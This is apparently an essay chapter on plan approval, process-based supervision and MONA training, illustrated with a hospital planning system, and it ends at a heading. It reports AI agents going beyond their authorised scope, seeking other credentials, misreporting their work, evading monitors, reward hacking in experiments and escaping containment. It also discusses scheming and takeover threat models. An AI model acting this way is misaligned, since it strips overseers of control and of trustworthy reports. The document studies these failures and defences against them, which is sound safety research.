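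Approving a plan works only if the system keeps to it. Systems often depart from a plan when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent was refused access partway through a task and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager" because the agent is still working toward the user's goal, but by means the user would not have approved. A hospital system that could find no nurses for its lounge would be in a similar position.

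On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October for work that needs little human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's own trials, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

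The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain saying it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Plan approval makes doing both harder, because the system must stop when a persistent one would improvise.

Tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, show how hard adherence is to measure. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a very different result from the UK's AI Security Institute. In its simulated cyber operations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other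 people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some tests it attacked even after testers had told it that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it recognised in its reasoning that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, a perfect score in one setting doesn't carry over to another. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A city would have to test the system on hospital work, for instance by giving it an approved plan that it cannot staff and seeing whether it comes back to ask.

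OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is a problem under plan approval because if the system fails to recruit the lounge's nurses and doesn't report it, the reviewers will believe that the plan is on course.

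The auditor therefore has to work from the hospital's own records. Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The city can also prevent some departures from the plan by giving the system access only to what the current stage requires. If the council has struck out step 3, the system should have no account that can change the arrivals software. Somebody at the hospital has to set up those accounts, because an agent may ask for more access than it needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full control of the whole account, and the automated checker stopped it.

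## The case for training on approved steps instead of results

Restricting a system's accounts limits what it can do but doesn't change the tendencies it learned in training, so reviewers may have to catch the same trick in plan after plan. Some AI researchers would rather change the training so that the system learns only from people's judgment of each step before it is taken.

### Approval-directed agents

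The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early version of this in 2014. In his essay, which appears as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

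Here $\arg\max$ means the action $a$ that makes the expression largest. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action whose results it expects to be best. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the moves most likely to win, while Arthur plays the moves Hugh would consider good. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by his own skill or Hugh's, whichever is weaker.

Christiano thought this was less of a handicap than it sounds, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in person. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on each decision, with assistants and powerful computers, and can judge matters as small as which line of play to examine next. The real Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and still have the day free.

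Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage with this approach. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur just does sloppy work, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, because someone might correct it.

The system's choices depend heavily on how the overseer rates them. Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse, but the same problem arises when the hospital system considers sending a frail patient home. Suppose the system estimates a 1% chance that she will come to harm there, and believes the overseer knows for certain whether she will. If the overseer gives whichever choice is actually better a 1 and the other a 0, sending her home has an expected rating of 0.99 and keeping her has 0.01, so the system sends her home. But if the overseer gives a needless extra night 0.995 and a harmful discharge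 0, keeping her has an expected rating of slightly more than 0.995, so the system keeps her. Christiano also wanted the overseer to rate an action by what the AI knew when it chose it, so that a reckless act gets no credit for turning out well.

### When results come too late

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made the general case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Christiano and another AI researcher, Jonathan Uesato. They offered two arguments.

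One argument for training on approved steps is that many important tasks have no results to train on, or the results arrive too late. A developer can measure within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy worked and repeat that thousands of times to train a system. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that AI will become good at persuading people and predicting the next half hour long before it is good at policy. Yet people often trust work whose results they haven't seen. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched one before.

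The other argument is that a system can't game an outcome measure if its training doesn't use one. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they reward a proxy, such as recorded waiting times. Once a system is clever enough to find that corrupting the measurement is easier than doing the work, outcome-based training will teach it to corrupt the measurement.

These arguments apply to different parts of the hospital's work. The recorded wait is available every evening, so a developer has plenty of results to train on, and the danger is that the system will learn to game the measure. Closing a rehabilitation ward may affect families and care homes for years, so the problem there is that the results arrive too late. A system trained only on quick results would learn a lot about the wait but almost nothing about how the closure affects families.

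Stuhlmüller and Byun were not confident that their approach would win. In computer vision and language processing, researchers began with systems built from understandable parts, but systems trained end to end on results later performed much better. Any process-based system faces the same pressure, because a developer can nearly always improve a chosen score by adjusting all the parts together, which leaves no part with a clear job of its own. They also describe compromises, such as a system that imitates decisions people approved in advance and uses predicted long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. For the city, that would be sensible if the prediction covered patients' health. If it covered only the recorded wait, the old incentive would return whenever a dishonest plan looked as good as an honest one.

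### Small steps or sealed thinking

People use "process-based supervision" to mean two different things. Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) that he realized this only through a 7,000-word comment thread in which he argued with Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Byrnes had assumed that Karnofsky used the term as Ought did.

Ought's version breaks a task into steps small enough for people to follow. If a woman wants to know whether iron supplements would help her, the system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each is a randomised trial on people like her, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. People can demonstrate or score each step separately. This is safer because it leaves the system little room to do hidden work between steps.

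*How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the task as producing a plan "that looks good to humans". The reward depends on whether the plan looks good, not on whether it works. Karnofsky's version allows as much hidden work as the developer likes. The system might think for five hours, in ways no human could follow, and then propose a single email. This counts as process-based supervision provided the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours and its training never takes account of what the email led to.

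A city that buys a "process-supervised" system should ask which kind it is getting. Byrnes originally objected that each printed step is the outcome of an unseen process, so a list of steps proves little about what produced it. Ought can answer that very little happens between the steps. Karnofsky can't give that answer, and his case depends on the training loop instead.

### Karnofsky's training loop

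Byrnes sets out the loop in detail. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. The system thinks about what to do next, for up to a fixed time, while sealed off from people and the live internet. It may use a stored copy of the internet.
2. It proposes a step in the real world. This can be a suggestion for people to carry out, or something a simple program could do at once, such as sending an email.
3. For a small share of proposals, the developers pause everything before the step happens. An overseer judges how reasonable it looks, perhaps by comparing it with other proposals the system made in the same situation.
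4. The developers use that score to adjust the system. The adjustment applies only to the thinking it has done since the previous step ended.
5. Work resumes. The system can see what its earlier steps led to and use this in its next proposal, but it earns no reward for it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, which depend on the step's effects on the world. Karnofsky's loop uses only one score, which the overseer gives before the step has any effect.

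Suppose the hospital system asks for an account that can edit arrival times, supposedly to correct typing errors. Sixteen steps later, it uses the account to take an hour off the longest waits. Under outcome-based training, the recorded wait falls, the system earns a reward, and part of the credit goes to the request for the account. The system then asks for such accounts more often, and perhaps for more powerful ones. Byrnes worries about this pattern because money, influence and computing power help with almost any task. If nobody notices the first small gain in power, training encourages a bigger one, and this can continue until people can no longer control the system.

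In Karnofsky's loop, the request for the account earns only the score the overseer gives it in advance. An overseer who believes the story about typing errors may mistakenly score it well, but the system gets nothing extra for what the account later makes possible. When the system proposes to change the waits, the overseer sees that proposal too, if it is chosen for audit. The loop removes the incentive to gain power or tamper with the world unnoticed for a later reward.

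Byrnes compares the system to an employee who believes, each time she is about to press Send, that the world will end immediately and that her boss will judge her on the email. She cares how it looks to the boss, but not what the recipient does with it. Real employees are never quite like this, since even a lazy one knows there will be a meeting next week. (Byrnes also expects the arrangement to cost a great deal of performance. He has since noted that the idea now goes by the name MONA as well.)

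Most proposals in the loop go ahead without an audit, so the city would still need its own reviewers if it wanted to refuse a particular step.

The system also has an incentive to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expects its explanations to become more elaborate and then turn into manipulation, or disinformation where the overseer can't check them. Karnofsky replies that this is unlikely to lead to an AI system escaping human control, and Byrnes agrees. That is a fair answer to worries about catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for a council, whose main worry is a plan that looks better than it is.

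The loop also relies on the seal. Byrnes thought it far-fetched that a system with no inclination to escape would break out by accident and be rewarded for it, and he expected ordinary security work to prevent this. Containment has since proved harder than it looked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sealed environments alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he was discussing a system with no inclination to escape, but a developer would need better security than he assumed.

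### The mathematics experiments

The best-known early experiments on scoring steps were in mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained language models on primary-school word problems, some using whether the final answer was right and others using feedback on the steps. Both kinds gave wrong answers about equally often, and scoring answers took less human labour. But getting correct steps as well as correct answers required human feedback on steps or a learned scorer that imitated it. Their best system reduced wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reduced the share of right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

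Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions that a model had written, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those labels. They then had the first model write many solutions to each test problem and used the second to choose the best. It chose a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* claimed a safety benefit too, since the method directly trains a model to produce a *chain of thought* (the text it writes while working toward an answer) that people endorse.

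These results support the idea that scoring steps can catch bad reasoning behind a good answer, which a council would want from someone checking a plan. But they provide little evidence about either of Ought's arguments. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem immediately, and no one can make a wrong answer look right by changing how things are counted, as a hospital could with its figures. The experiments also scored whether steps were correct, whereas the overseer of a hospital plan has to judge whether a step is wise.

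The scores are long out of date as measures of ability. Developers moved on to *reasoning models*, which, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, learn to reason through reinforcement learning and produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. In mathematics and programming, much of the reward comes from checking the final answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had tried scoring steps with little success. It had trouble defining a step, judging whether a step was correct, and stopping the model from exploiting the scorer.

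Developers still worry about reward hacking, but many now try to repair the outcome measure instead of abandoning it. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. (A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough to go ahead.) According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend cleaning up training tasks and adjusting graders to penalise models for exploiting a test. This may work well for programming, but it is much harder for a decision like closing a hospital ward, because nobody has a reliable grader for it.

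### Aims that training did not reward

Byrnes objects that removing the reward for long-term scheming does not guarantee that a system has no long-term aims. A good overseer scores a step partly by what she expects it to lead to, so predicting consequences also helps a system score well. In training, the steps that score well are mostly those with good expected consequences. The system could therefore come to aim for the consequences themselves, and nobody would see the difference, because a system with that aim would also score well.

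Training strengthens a long-term aim as long as the same steps serve both the aim and the score. Byrnes accepts that a system would do worse in training if it gave up score now for some later benefit, but the aim and the score may conflict only after training, in a situation unlike any the system has met. For example, a hospital system that had come to care about short waits might discover that 9% of patients are returning within a week. That is above the limit at which its plan must halt, so reporting the figure would stop the programme. If the system can hide the figure on its first attempt, correction comes too late.

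Byrnes thinks long hidden thinking makes this more likely. To produce a good proposal after five hours of thinking, a system has to set subgoals, invent strategies, notice what it is confused about and predict how the overseer will react. A system with long-term aims could use the same skills against the people supervising it. Byrnes would worry much less about a system that thought only briefly between steps, as in Ought's version, but he doubts it could get much useful work done.

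Karnofsky replies, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that such a failure is possible but noticeably less likely than one caused by rewarding unintended results. He thinks there is a significant chance that the problem never appears in systems trained his way. Byrnes shares some of this optimism, but only for systems that learn almost entirely by imitating human writing, with a tiny amount of reinforcement learning at the end. He thinks such a system would plan ahead only in ways typical of humans, which would not include launching a coup against humanity. Developers have moved away from that approach with reasoning models, so his optimism is harder to justify today.

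Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. Karnofsky's limited point still seems right to me: a system that has never benefited from tampering is a better starting point than one that has. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, made a similarly limited claim for that method on the podcast AXRP (2025), where he agreed that it mostly addresses bad behavior that training rewarded, rather than bad aims that a model picked up in some other way.

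Paul Christiano recognized this difficulty in his original essay. Arthur might pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh's ratings, and Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether this could be avoided. He suggested making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Such an agent wouldn't look for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. But the obvious way to do this for a language model is to score its chain of thought, and developers now have a strong reason not to do that.

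### Approving actions and approving thoughts

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants the reasoning to stay informative because its monitors read it, and it points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can change the text without changing the model's behavior, which makes the text a worse guide to what the model will do.

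Keeping to the rule takes care. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

This looks like a reversal, since OpenAI had earlier counted human-endorsed reasoning as a benefit of scoring steps. The rule conflicts with any version of process-based supervision that scores the chain of thought itself, but it is compatible with Karnofsky's loop, where the overseer scores only what the system proposes to do. The adjustment still changes how the system thinks, but the score doesn't depend on what it wrote while thinking.

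In the hospital example, training would score the plan but not the working notes. An overseer would score the proposal to replace the arrivals software, including its explanation, and should expect that explanation to be persuasive whether or not it is true. The notes might show that the 15 minutes come from starting the clock later. A separate monitor could read them and alert the developers, but if the overseer marked the step down because of the notes, training would be scoring them too. The overseer therefore has to find the problem in the proposal, without the most useful evidence about it.

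## How MONA trains a system toward plans its overseers can foresee

In Karnofsky's loop, an overseer scores a step before it has any effect, and nothing that happens later changes the score. MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, formalizes this idea. The optimization is myopic because training adjusts each step only for that step's own score, but the approval behind that score is non-myopic because it includes the overseer's forecast of what the step will be good for later. Farquhar and colleagues claim that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking even when the overseer can't recognise the hacking.

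### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose action at each step gives the highest total of present and expected later rewards:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $\pi(s_i)$ is the action $a$ that the policy $\pi$ takes in it. The reward at step $i$ is $r_i$, the last step is $T$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the ways things might go.

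MONA keeps only the first of these rewards and adds a forecast:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left(r^I_i + r^A_i\right)$$

The immediate reward, $r^I_i$, is what the action earns at once. The approval reward, $r^A_i$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA can therefore still encourage opening the new unit beside the emergency room, which loses 1 point at first, if the overseer forecasts that the unit will be worth 9. The 9 comes from her judgment, whereas in ordinary training it would come from the recorded results.

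How capable the system becomes depends on how good the overseers' forecasts are. Suppose the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn if she took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the system then earns at least as much as the expert, because it always picks the best action for her to take over from, and the action she would have chosen is among its options. It will usually earn less than a system trained in the ordinary way, because it can't learn a strong move whose point no overseer saw, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo.

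Developers can also let training look a few steps ahead before approval takes over:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r^I_i + \gamma r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^M r^I_{i+M} + r^A_{i+M+1}\right]$$

The number $M$ sets how far ahead actual rewards count. Rewards beyond that point are ignored completely, rather than gradually reduced as they are when discounting with $\gamma$. (The paper's indexing is slightly inconsistent, because this formula adds up $M+1$ rewards but $M=1$ in the experiments means MONA with a horizon of one step.) If $M$ covers the whole task, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A longer horizon usually makes the system more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacks, though Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

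### A worked example

Suppose the hospital system's training has two steps. At step 1 the system chooses how to measure waiting, and at step 2 it runs the emergency room and earns a reward based on the recorded wait. The overseer gives 0.90 to an honest measure, which starts the clock when patients arrive, and 0.85 to a lenient one, which starts it at the first assessment. The system has explained that nurses record assessment times more reliably. She finds this plausible but slightly prefers the usual method.

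| Measure chosen at step 1 | Score at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Lenient | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

Ordinary training with $\gamma = 1$ favors the lenient measure because its total score is higher, 1.85 against 1.50. MONA favors the honest measure because it compares only the step 1 scores, 0.90 against 0.85. It then trains step 2 separately, so the system learns to get its 0.60 by actually shortening waits. The MONA-trained system's recorded results look worse than those of the ordinarily trained system.

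The overseer could also have stopped ordinary training from picking the lenient measure, but only by scoring it below 0.50. She would be unlikely to score it that low unless she had worked out how much it would be worth at step 2. Under MONA, she only has to score the honest measure slightly higher. Discounting would not have helped much, since ordinary training picks the honest measure only if $\gamma$ is below 0.125, which makes the training almost myopic.

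The protection disappears if the overseer is wrong about step 1. If the explanation about reliable nurses convinces her and she scores the lenient measure 0.95, MONA trains the system to choose it over the other measure, which scores 0.90. If she scores both measures 0.90, training favors neither, and the system will probably keep choosing whichever it tended to choose before.

The protection also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If a single step included choosing the measure and running the emergency room for a month, the step would contain the whole hack and MONA would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough that an overseer can judge it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable harm on its own. Lindner gave Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, the example of a research agent. Developers might let it work for an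 hour and score whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinarily trained system chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the present situation and reward and all later ones. A MONA system has one only over the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

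The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. A system has a control incentive over something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to anything that counts toward the action's score. In ordinary training, the choice of measure affects how the hospital records waits next month, which affects next month's reward, and that reward counts toward the choice's score. Under MONA, the choice still affects next month's reward, but that reward no longer counts toward the choice's score.

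Training rewards the overseer's approval, so the system still gains by making the overseer believe that a step will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A step that looks best to the overseer might happen to set up a hack, which the system would then find by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because it is hard to stumble on a strategy that looks good for a long time but is secretly bad.

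### The three experiments

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards, including the same scores for individual steps. The only difference was whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. This matters because many developers who say they use process supervision score each step but still train on the total. A system trained that way learns steps that look good and also earn a high final reward, and these can include hacks that nobody notices.

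In the test-driven development task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the program. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for validity and correctness, and the program earned a reward based on the share of those tests it passed. Developers would likewise rely on a system's own measure of success if they could not check its work independently, as the council would if the hospital system designed its waiting-time statistics. The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the instructions described it as a bad programmer.

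After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating in a way that anyone who read its work could see. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Its programs did badly on separate tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back. The model trained with MONA wrote a program for the same problem that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on the held-back tests.

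Filan asked why the model trained with MONA didn't also learn to write trivial tests, since those are correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model was told to judge correctness but probably also gave higher scores to tests that covered more. He thinks people would behave similarly, because ten identical tests look odd even to someone who can't say what is wrong with them. That is reasonable, but the result may then have depended on a slight preference, like the 0.05 in the hospital example. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

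The model sometimes also wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it. The team removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs.

The loan application experiment tested whether a system would really follow a rule about what it may consider. The same model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

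Ordinary training raised the model's score above 0.4, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on the applications. The model's score fell sharply, so its decisions had depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run the team accidentally reversed the monitor's effect, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinarily trained model still used nationality without mentioning it. A lack of alerts from a monitor is therefore poor evidence that a system is following a rule, even if training never penalized the system for triggering them. A city that forbids its hospital system from rationing beds by age could use the team's check, changing the ages in a set of test records to see whether the plan changes.

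Lindner told Filan that with stronger training the model might have come to depend on nationality under MONA too, though he wasn't sure.

The remaining experiment, **Camera Dropbox**, was a game on a four-by-four grid, which allowed many more steps than the language-model tasks. The system is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so the highest-scoring strategy is to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in. The team took its approval scores from a policy that already played as intended, and added random noise to imitate less reliable overseers.

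The system did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. Noise made the one-step system worse at the task, and a longer horizon made up for some of that. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon at which the system performed well without hacking. Longer horizons were also safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. But a developer working on a real hospital system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so she would have to guess low.

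The team also started one system from a policy that always blocked the camera. Ordinary training would have rewarded this behavior, but MONA training removed it. This suggests that MONA can remove hacks a system has already learned, as well as steer it away from ones it hasn't tried.

All three tasks were artificial, and the team designed them to make hacking easy to provoke and observe. It also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

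### Why approval must not depend on results

MONA works only if the overseer scores how good a step looks, without checking how it turned out. If she waited for December's figures before scoring January's choice of measure, the lenient measure would get credit for the short waits it records and the hack would pay again. She can put as much effort into her forecast as she likes. The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues would allow thousands of hours of research into a step's likely consequences, or an explanation from the system of why the step is valuable. (A reply in the discussion below the post suggests one exception for agents that use computers. The overseer could see the screen that appears right after a click, which should prevent silly mistakes at little risk.)

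Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the proposal for new arrivals software, they are:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the project herself and approves the software if it would help her. This rules out any plan that she couldn't complete.
2. She predicts how useful the software will be if the system continues the project, but does not watch what it does next. The team expects this to be the right method in many cases and used it for its main experiments.
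3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market.
4. She finishes the project herself, in a realistic simulation or in the real hospital, and uses the resulting reward. The system can now gain by nudging her into completing a hack without realising it.
5. The system finishes the project in a simulation, and she scores the simulated result. This is close to ordinary training, except that the system can't learn tricks that depend on something missing from the simulation.
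6. The system finishes the project in the real hospital, and she scores the real result. This is ordinary training under another name.

A prediction market has the same weakness here as in Hanson's futarchy. Traders who notice that the software starts the clock later will bet on a shorter recorded wait. The overseer would see a favourable price and approve the software without knowing that she was rewarding the later start.

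In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results. They gave each summary to a frozen model, meaning one that training no longer changed, and used the reward for that model's loan decision as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though the system could no longer coordinate with its own future self. The system learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decisions that depended on nationality.

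A hospital developer could easily make the same mistake. She might score each proposed step by running last year's scheduling software in a simulation and measuring the average wait. If a proposed step starts measuring waits later, the simulated average falls even though the old software does nothing to game the measurement.

An overseer who only imagines the future can also go wrong. Filan pointed out that this happens if she foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but not that the system will get it by bad means. She is safe if she doesn't foresee the reward, or if she foresees the bad means as well. Lindner thought that a person who thinks a plan through is unlikely to foresee the reward without the means, but he agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

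Filan's other example, delegation, seems more worrying. Suppose the system proposes paying a consultancy for every minute it takes off the recorded wait. The overseer can confidently predict that the wait will fall but has no idea how, so approving this step amounts to approving a goal. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this kind of approval but had no general way to do so. An overseer could refuse all delegation, but nearly every large plan involves relying on somebody else to achieve something.

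### A test with learned approval

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that could already play properly, so its forecasts were exact until the team added noise. Nobody has such a policy for a hospital. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath (2026) tried using approval learned from examples instead. He trained one simple model to predict whether play would end as intended and another to predict whether it would end in hacking. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second.

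| Training | Games with hacking | Games played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data the original team released, so they do not independently confirm that team's result. Only the figures for learned approval are new. Learned approval produced no hacking, but the system also failed at the task most of the time.

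This is weak evidence about learned approval. Heath is a single independent researcher working with a toy game. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most settings only once. He points out that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, his system might have learned to play properly or to block the camera.

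His method also learns from examples of hacking, so somebody has to recognise the hack first. MONA's main attraction is that it can work even when nobody has recognised the hack. A more useful test would train the approval model on examples from people who had never thought of blocking the camera.

### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised this approach in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. He argued, as Byrnes later did, that short-sighted training can still produce a system that plans ahead, because planning helps it propose steps that the overseer expects to have good results.

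In Filan's version of Ngo's example, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest and expects the book to sell well. She doesn't realise that the finished book will be pro-AI propaganda. Her approval therefore rewards the first step of a long and harmful plan, even though nothing after that paragraph affects the training.

Lindner accepted that such a plan could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training improves a system by small changes, and each change has to raise the overseer's approval. The objection seemed to him to assume a system that already plans far ahead and works against its overseer.

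Filan was less sure and invented a case in which small changes would be enough. An AI system that makes chemicals produces one by accident that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and content. She foresees that she will approve of the chemical once she has taken it, so she approves of it now, and training makes the next one a little stronger. Lindner did not object to the logic. He thought the overseer's forecast had let the later reward influence her approval, and that the remaining question was how often this would happen.

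Ngo also doubted that approval is easier to get right than reward. Myopic training makes people work out a plan's consequences, which they might have wanted the system to do. And if people could give perfect approval, they could also turn it into a perfect reward for ordinary training. Supporters can reply that real overseers make mistakes, and that mistakes in reward can do more damage than mistakes in approval. A small error in a long-term reward can make it worthwhile for a system to gather power or resist correction, since both help it collect more of the wrong reward. A small error in approval usually leads to a slightly bad step, and the overseer gets another chance at the next step.

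That reply seems right about ordinary mistakes. It is weaker for irreversible steps, such as closing a ward, because there may be no useful next chance. It also assumes that the overseer would refuse an obvious grab for power. That is plausible if the system asks openly, but less so if it has learned what she likes to hear.

Another worry is that a system might reason about its aims during a single step and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. For example, the hospital system could sign a five-year software contract that only a system like itself can manage. MONA doesn't reward this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't rule it out either. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern in their blog post and trace it largely to discussions such as Ngo's. The experiments can't settle it, because they used small models on short tasks that gave a system little reason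 to plan for its later selves.

### When to use MONA

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because those systems were too weak and their uses too low in stakes to justify the possible loss of performance. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first and to fix reward hacking when they found it. They expected this approach to stop working once systems could hack undetected or prevent people from fixing them. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to assume that the stakes are low, though it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the attack.

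Even in 2025 they made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. Training removes the failures that the monitor catches, but the ones it misses survive and spread. Early discharge of frail patients might qualify, because a few hidden failures could kill people.

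Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which Lindner described to Filan as "kind of MONA already". The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters more for agents that take many actions before anyone scores the result, as a hospital system probably would.

The original team had hoped to test MONA on more realistic tasks of this kind, but in early attempts the agents were too weak to learn from any reinforcement learning, with or without MONA. Lindner expected such tests to be much easier by 2025. According to the discussion below the post by Farquhar and colleagues, the core team has since moved on to other work and would like somebody else to run the tests.

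## The case that approval fails when plans exceed human understanding

MONA and a council's vote both depend on somebody judging from a description whether a step is a good idea. Some people who study AI risk think humans will lose this ability as systems improve, and that approval will then become a formality. A milder version of the problem can arise with a hospital plan even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

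### Three acceptable steps

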